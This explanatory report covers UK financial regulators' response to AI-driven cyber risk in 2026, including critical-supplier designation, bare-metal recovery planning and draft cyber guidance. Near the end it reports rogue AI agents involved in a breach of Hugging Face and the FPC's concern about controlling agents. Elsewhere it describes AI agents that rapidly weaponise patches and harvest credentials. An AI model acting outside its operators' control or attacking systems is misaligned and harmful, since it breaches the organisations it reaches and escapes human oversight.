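On 17 November the Treasury designated five more suppliers as critical third parties: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). That brought the total to nine, and the Treasury had designated none of them for developing AI models. BlackRock supplies investment management technology through its Aladdin platform. Form3, a payments company, runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments keep moving if one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026).

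The Treasury had a defensible reason to leave out the AI developers. The legal test is about what would happen if a service stopped, and in March the FPC had found that few firms used advanced AI for core decisions. If a chatbot company's service went down for a day, many bank employees would work more slowly, but payments would probably continue. A similar outage of Amazon's cloud could interrupt payments.

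This reason may not apply for long. According to HSF Kramer, the Mills Review predicted that much critical financial infrastructure would run on AI by 2030. Banks may depend on AI developers for security even sooner. If 20 banks came to rely on one company's model to find flaws and test their fixes, losing access to it during a wave of attacks could threaten financial stability, even though no payments passed through it.

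From 18 March 2027, new rules will require firms to report operational incidents and their arrangements with important suppliers, which should help the regulators decide which suppliers to recommend. Until then, the regulators are more likely to overlook a small company that many banks use.

### What designation could do about Mythos

Designation is most useful when attackers find a flaw in a shared service. If a model like Mythos found a weakness in the software that separates one cloud customer's data from another's, and 30 British banks used that cloud, only the provider could fix it. Before July, each bank would have had to ask for information under its own contract, and a small bank might have waited a long time for a reply. Now the regulators can ask once on behalf of the sector, and the provider has to keep them and its customers informed during a major incident. Afterwards, the regulators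 can demand an independent report on why the fix took so long.

They cannot write the fix themselves, though, and the FPC was more worried about small suppliers than about the four cloud providers. Bailey told MPs to be mindful of other technology suppliers that might fall below the threshold for designation. The Treasury expects to designate only a few suppliers, so customers of a small, specialised supplier will normally still have to manage the risk themselves.

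Designating Anthropic would have done much less. The regime protects banks from the failure of a service they buy, but the danger from Mythos is that somebody uses it to attack them. The regulators could have asked how Anthropic kept its service to British financial firms running, but the regime would not have let them delay the model's release or decide who else could use it. With an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, there may be no supplier to oversee.

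The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is closer to what the regime was designed for, because customers suddenly lost a service. If Anthropic had been designated, it would have had to communicate promptly with British regulators and firms about its critical services, but it would still have had to obey the American order that led to the withdrawal. Designation also could not have given Mythos to the British banks that had been waiting for it since April.

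Controlling the models themselves would need different powers. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange on 16 June in which a peer argued that voluntary cooperation was no longer enough and that AISI should be able to delay or prevent the launch of a dangerous model. The minister replied that AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before their launch, and that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators. This help was valuable, but AISI could run the tests only because the developer had agreed to them.

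In October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A month later another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the gaps in British law still included the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of power to stop a dangerous one.

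## Recovery plans and draft cyber guidance, October and November 2026

On 15 October 2026 Sarah Breeden spoke in Bangkok at the annual meeting of the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms. She told bankers that "it's not enough now to assume that the cyber attackers won't get through". According to CNA's *Banks need 'bare metal' recovery in face of AI risks*, she called AI a "systemic risk" to global financial infrastructure and said the Bank was working with lenders on ways to recover from very deep attacks. Her worst fear was waking up to find one of the most important banks, or a piece of core infrastructure, paralysed.

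British rules had long required banks to plan for disruption instead of relying on their defences. Breeden was now asking them to plan for much worse damage. She wanted banks to consider "bare metal recovery options" for their core services, and to think about recovery "end-to-end across the financial system". Bare metal recovery means rebuilding systems on computers with nothing installed. In June she had already asked whether the authorities should demand stronger recovery from firms, according to MLex's *Regulators should check whether current rules are fit for AI* (2026). Two days before the Bangkok meeting, Reuters reported in *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), published by Khaleej Times, that British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine bare metal plans.

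The press used the term "bare metal" loosely. Reuters described bare metal systems as entirely independent of a bank's main technology and able to "kick in" if that technology is compromised, which describes a stand-in. A bank might well need both a stand-in and a bare metal rebuild, which is slower and more thorough because the bank rebuilds its critical system from scratch.

### Rebuilding a payment system from nothing

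If an attacker has taken over a bank's payment system and the servers that manage staff logins, restoring last night's back-up onto the same machines could let him back in. He would still control the logins and may have hidden a program in the back-up. Restoring a back-up this way is the ordinary remedy for a broken system, and it works well after a failed disk or a faulty update.

In a bare metal rebuild, the bank treats everything the attacker could have reached as suspect. The hours below are invented, but the order is typical:

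1. Staff disconnect the payment system and decide to rebuild it. They work from instructions and phone numbers kept outside the bank's network, since email may be down too (4 hours).
2. They prepare clean machines in an isolated environment with no link to the old network. They also check the firmware, the software built into the hardware, because an attacker's program there can survive the wiping of a disk (8 hours).
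3. They build new login and network systems, with new passwords and encryption keys. These come first because every other system relies on them to decide whom to let in (12 hours).
4. They install the operating systems, databases and payment program from trusted copies stored offline, and close the flaw the attacker used (20 hours).
5. They load the bank's records from a back-up that nobody can alter, look for tampering, and compare the records with those of other banks and the payment system (24 hours).
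6. They test everything, get an outside expert to confirm that it is safe, and reconnect in stages (24 hours).

The total is 92 hours, whereas the FPC's deadline for critical payments is the end of the day. The FPC allows exceptions, but people cannot easily wait almost four days for their wages.

A stand-in facility is meant to cover that gap with a small, separate system that does a few essential things, such as approving card payments up to a limit and sending the most urgent transfers. It needs its own logins, and preferably different software from a different supplier. Otherwise, the attack that disabled the main system may disable it too.

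| | Restoring a back-up | Bare metal rebuild | Stand-in facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank does | Copies saved programs and data onto existing systems | Builds new systems in isolation, then loads checked data | Switches to a small separate system |
| Service afterwards | Full | Full | Minimum |
| Time for the invented bank | Hours | About four days | Minutes to hours |
| Best suited to | A failed disk or faulty update | An attacker who may control everything | Urgent payments during a rebuild |
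| Main weakness | May bring the attacker back | Too slow on its own | May share the main system's flaws or false data |

### Where a rebuild can fail

Data is usually harder to replace than software. If the invented bank handles 500,000 payments a day, and the attacker began changing records ten days before anyone noticed, the last trustworthy copy is ten days old and staff have to reconstruct or check five million payments. The payment system's operator can supply records of money that moved between banks, but not of a new overdraft limit or a changed address. Sukand Ramachandran of the consultancy BCG told Reuters that banks need to keep separate, clean copies of their most important data. Otherwise, he warned, customers might not be able to get their money and payments could fail well beyond one bank.

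Stand-ins have a similar problem. A facility that copies balances from the main system every minute will also copy false ones within a minute. Copying them once a day gives the bank longer to spot tampering, but a customer may be able to spend money that has already left the account.

A bank that rebuilds by reinstalling the same program from a clean copy also reinstalls every weakness in it, and investigators may need more than 20 hours to find out which one the attacker used. Fixing that flaw may not stop an attacker using a model like Mythos, who could look for another while the bank is still rebuilding.

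Some failures come from neglect. A bank may have stored the code for a 20-year-old settlement program without the instructions for installing it, or kept the encryption keys for its back-ups on the network it has just disconnected. Staff would probably discover such mistakes in a full rehearsal, but would be much less likely to notice them by reading the plan.

Breeden's phrase "end-to-end" matters because a bank that has rebuilt its systems perfectly still cannot make payments if the payment system is down or other banks refuse to reconnect to it. Several banks rebuilding at once might also need the same supplier's engineers or spare capacity from the same cloud company, so each bank's plan could look sound to its own board and still depend on help that would not be available.

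### The cost of recovery

Reuters' sources said that such systems were expensive to build and maintain but gave no figure. Much of the expense continues after construction, because a bank has to pay for idle machines, staff who know how to use them, and rehearsals. The bank also has to repeat every change to the live system in the recovery copy, so the faster patching that the authorities want makes good recovery more expensive.

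Leaving this decision to each bank is difficult because much of the damage from an outage falls on other people. Suppose a recovery facility costs £50 million a year and would prevent all the harm from a four-day outage caused by a cyber attack. The outage would cost the bank £500 million and everyone else £4.5 billion. Counting only its own losses, the bank should pay for the facility if it thinks the yearly chance of such an attack is above 10%. For the country as a whole, the facility is worth having if the chance is above 1%. If the true chance is 3%, a well-run bank that considers only its shareholders will not build it.

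Even so, the British authorities intended to work with the industry rather than introduce new requirements, according to Reuters. The European Central Bank had been stricter in July, giving its lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled threats, including better back-up and recovery. Nobody yet knows the best design for these systems, so the British approach avoids a hasty rule that could make every bank build the wrong one. But collaboration without a deadline does little to close the gap between 10% and 1%.

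Ordinary customers can keep a second bank account as a cheap backup. In early December Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that he had two accounts and that others might consider the same, according to LBC's *AI minister suggests precaution people can take amid threat of cyber attacks*. He also called British banks some of the best protected in the world. His advice is sensible as long as the two accounts do not depend on the same systems, which customers may find hard to check when one company owns several brands.

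### The incidents of October 2026

Financial firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years. Only June 2023 had more, with 49, according to CNA's *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years*.

The October total was 52% above an earlier peak, which implies that the peak was 25 incidents. Press accounts date that peak differently. CNA put it 18 months earlier, which would be April 2025. The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* placed it "in May", within an 18-month period, without giving the year. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) gives May 2025. This is probably right, because May 2025 is the first month of the 18 that ended in October 2026 and is close to CNA's date.

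Firms reported 63 cyber incidents in 2025/26, and the yearly number had fallen by almost three-quarters in four years, according to Insurance Age's *FOI*, an article based on a freedom of information request. If the FCA counted incidents the same way in both periods, firms reported more than seven times as many in October 2026 as in an average month of 2025/26.

These numbers are small, and they do not show how serious each incident was or whether the attacker used AI. Firms may also report more readily when regulators are paying attention. CNA linked the record 49 incidents in June 2023 to the MOVEit breach, in which criminals exploited a flaw in a file-transfer program that many organisations used. That breach happened almost three years before Anthropic announced Mythos, and it supports the FPC's view that shared software is one of the main ways problems can reach many firms at once.

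Evidence from outside Britain makes it less likely that October was a statistical accident. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to attacks, insure against them or sell security technology, and many reported 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier or than in the rest of 2026. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Firms Turn Down Work As Breeches Jump 100%* (2026) reports that people in the industry called the month "Black October". On 29 October, the day hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year.

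Experts told Reuters that freely available tools for running AI agents had made hackers much more effective. In November the FBI warned about one of these tools, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against several industries, including finance. In some intrusions they gained privileged access to a company's systems in under three hours. Unlike the companies in the Reuters survey, the FBI does not profit from alarm. Its warning is a good reason to take Breeden's literally, because three hours is far too little time for a bank whose change committee meets once a week to respond.

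### The draft guidance

The Bank, the PRA and the FCA opened a joint consultation on cyber risk and resilience on 19 November (FCA GC26/9, PRA CP17/26). Firms have until 26 February 2027 to respond. The regulators proposed guidance on how to meet existing rules on governance, operational resilience, operational risk and suppliers, but no new rules. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that "our response shouldn't always be more rules" and that firms had asked what good cyber resilience looked like, according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*.

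The guidance would apply to banks, building societies, insurers, market infrastructure and other firms subject to the FCA's operational resilience chapter (SYSC 15A). ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* mentions payment institutions, electronic money institutions and investment exchanges. Certain cryptoasset firms will join them on 25 October 2027. UK branches of overseas firms are outside the scope, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). The scope is therefore narrower than that of the May joint statement, which was addressed to every regulated firm.

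The draft has six parts: governance, identifying and assessing risks, protection, detection, response and recovery, and assurance and continuous improvement. The joint statement had no separate headings for detection or assurance. Detection deserves one because firms often failed to notice intruders in the regulators' simulated attacks in 2025, and a bank cannot start a rebuild until it knows that someone has broken in.

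ITPro lists several of the measures. Firms should monitor their systems in real time and keep an up-to-date inventory of their technology and what it depends on. They should follow "least privilege", giving each person or program only the access it needs, and "zero trust", checking every request for access even when it comes from inside the network. Board members should have enough expertise between them to take responsibility for cyber strategy.

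The Paypers reports that the regulators expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without relying on back-ups that may have been compromised. This goes further than the October position Reuters described, in which supervisors encouraged the largest banks to examine such plans. A firm can examine a plan and decide that it costs too much, but that decision will be harder to defend once the regulators have written that it should be able to rebuild, even though they have made no new rule.

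#### A common measure

All the firms in scope would have to refer to the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) when they develop their defences and judge how mature those defences are. The NCSC designed the CAF for organisations that run essential services. Its four broad objectives are managing security risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them, and limiting their effects. Each objective has a set of outcomes, and each outcome has indicators that help an assessor decide whether the organisation has achieved it. For back-ups, an assessor would want to see secure copies that staff have tested and can reach in an emergency, not just a policy document that mentions back-ups.

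The CAF partly supplies the common measure of progress that the joint statement lacked, and the regulators propose to use it as a key benchmark in supervision. A supervisor could ask 20 banks about the same outcome and see which have fallen behind. However, the framework measures how good a firm's arrangements are and cannot by itself show whether the firm is keeping up with new flaws. A bank could do well on its vulnerability process in January and have a growing backlog of unfixed flaws by June.

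#### Costs and supervision

The regulators' cost-benefit analysis is slightly at odds with the message that nothing new is required. If the guidance only explains existing duties, a firm that already meets them should face almost no extra costs. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the regulators expect clearer wording to prompt firms to review their arrangements and, where necessary, fix gaps, which the regulators evidently believe some firms have.

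Katharine Braddick, the PRA's chief executive, had prepared firms for this in a speech the evening before. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, she told them to pay more attention to operational and cyber resilience and said the PRA would give both materially greater weight in its supervision. The greater weight could matter more to a bank than the legal status of the guidance, because a bank's supervisors speak to its executives throughout the year and can commission an outside report on it, while a formal penalty for breaking a rule may come years later or never.

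The guidance also matters to individual executives. Under the senior managers' regime, the person in charge of an area must take reasonable steps to prevent failures in it, and A&O Shearman expects the guidance to shape how supervisors judge those steps after an attack. A head of technology who decided against a rebuild facility in 2025 could say that nobody had asked for one. If the draft survives consultation, the same decision in 2027 will need a written reason, and expense alone may not be a strong one.

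### The effective practices on AI

The draft guidance, like the rules it explains, is not specific to any technology. The regulators put their material on AI into a separate document of "effective practices" and published another on quantum computers, which may one day break some of the encryption that protects payments. Neither is open to formal consultation. The Paypers suggested that firms' responses might shape the AI material, but LBC and Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) both report that it is outside the consultation. Financial News also describes the AI practices as non-binding.

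The regulators probably separated the two because advice on AI could be out of date by the end of a consultation, whereas a list of practices is easy to revise. The consultation will stay open for 99 days, and the regulators then have to read the responses and write a final version. However, firms have no formal chance to point out impractical advice in the list, and supervisors cannot rely on it as heavily.

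The practices put more emphasis on time than the May joint statement did, but they add no legal duty to it. In its version of the May statement, the Bank of England asked firms to deal with flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale". In November the authorities warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. A&O Shearman reports that the regulators still considered basic cyber hygiene fundamental but thought firms urgently needed to strengthen their security. The change reflects six months of experience, including the tests and attacks in which AI turned published fixes into working exploits.

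The practices followed the FCA's September review of how firms were using frontier AI for defence. Much of that review concerned what the industry calls harness engineering, which covers the environment, controls and processes that make a model's output useful, safe and reliable (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). For example, a bank might let a model read its payment code but not change it, require the model to prove each suspected flaw with a test, and have an engineer check the result before it goes to the team that writes fixes. Two banks using the same model could get very different results depending on how well they build and run the harness. A small lender without people who can do this therefore gains less from access to a powerful model than it might expect.

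A&O Shearman's lawyers drew on recent incidents to describe the attacks such defences must withstand. AI agents turn a new patch into an exploit within hours and use it against many organisations at once. Inside a network, they collect passwords and keys from wherever staff have left them and try them on many systems in parallel. A bank has to replace those credentials faster than the agents can use them, but revoking the password a payment program uses to reach its database also stops the payments.

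The firm also warned about using AI to investigate an attack. An AI tool can read millions of log entries quickly, but it makes mistakes, and the bank may repeat a mistake from an early summary in its report to its regulator and leave it uncorrected. If the tool wrongly indicates that the attacker never reached the back-ups, the bank may also restore a compromised copy while rebuilding its systems.

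### What industry and outside experts thought

Most of the published reactions were favourable. Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, whose framework the regulators had adopted, welcomed the guidance. Beverley Griffiths, who teaches security and resilience at Buckinghamshire New University, told LBC that the regulators were right to focus on resilience instead of security alone, because incidents were increasingly likely and firms had to be able to limit the damage and restore services.

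Several security companies liked the guidance for reasons related to their own products. Phil Skelton of eSentire, which monitors clients' networks, told ITPro that banks often put serving customers ahead of patching because they have to run around the clock. Andrew Bud of iProov, which verifies people's identities, argued that "attackers log in more than they hack in". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the regulators' tests support his point. Their simulated attackers had got into banks by using weak passwords and deceiving helpdesks, which patching would not have prevented.

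Janet Bastiman of Napier AI, which sells tools for detecting financial crime, warned that a bank reduced to its minimum service might drop its checks for fraud and money laundering to keep payments moving, just when criminals know that it is in trouble. She wanted firms to maintain those checks during a disruption. That would make a stand-in facility larger and more expensive, but one that let fraudulent payments through would be a poor investment.

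The cost of cyber defence may also change which firms survive. Rob Kaplan, vice chairman of Goldman Sachs, said in December that it was one reason for more mergers, since firms need the money to invest in defence. He was speaking about banking in general, but his point raises a difficulty for the British guidance. If small lenders respond by merging or renting their systems from the same few suppliers, each may become better defended while the sector depends on fewer companies.

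### The FPC's judgement in November

In its half-yearly report, which the Bank of England published on 26 November, the FPC judged that cyber and operational risks had "risen significantly" since July and had become a more prominent threat to financial stability. It pointed to more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models, and the growing number of firms that depend on the same technology and suppliers.

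In the Bank of England's survey for the second half of 2025, a record 86% of responding firms put cyber attacks among the five biggest risks to the financial system. The share was 82% in the next survey. In the second half of 2026, cyber attack and geopolitics were the two risks that respondents cited most. The Paypers also reported that 88% expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate to high effect on their own risk over the next two years. That figure would be more useful if it separated "moderate" from "high", since a bank that expects a moderate effect will spend much less than one that expects a high effect.

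In July the FPC's scenarios had mostly concerned criminals or hostile states using AI, and firms making mistakes as they hurried to patch. By November it was also worried about agents that nobody fully controls. It wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control single agents, and to predict what happens when several interact. In October Reuters had reported one such incident, in which rogue agents developed by OpenAI were involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. A bank would rebuild its systems in much the same way whether a person or an AI agent had broken in. But the danger can also come from the bank's own defensive agents, which may have the privileged access that an attacker wants.

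On 9 November, Governor Bailey called for more extensive testing of models before and after release, and for better reporting and monitoring of incidents, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. The Bank cannot order an AI developer to do either.

The FPC also linked cyber risk to the markets. It found investors' financing of AI increasingly complex, circular and opaque, and thought several weak points in the financial system were now more likely to fail together. An attack that stopped a large bank's payments would be much harder to manage while AI shares were collapsing, because other banks would then be least willing to lend to customers waiting for their money.

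In his annual letter of 28 October, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), the Chancellor, John Healey, told the FPC that understanding the risks from AI was critical to adopting it safely. He asked it to consider frontier models and AI agents, and to monitor the critical third parties regime and the sector's dependence on a few suppliers. But he also wanted regulation to be internationally competitive and proposals to be backed, wherever practicable, by robust quantitative analysis of their impact, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026).

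That last request makes it harder to turn rebuild plans into a firm requirement. The cost of a recovery facility is fairly easy to estimate, but the benefit depends on the chance of an attack that has never happened in Britain, and in July the FPC declined to give a probability for one. Unless the FPC makes a rough estimate or the Chancellor accepts a case without one, the largest banks will decide for themselves how much to spend, under pressure from supervisors who now have a clearer idea of what to ask for.
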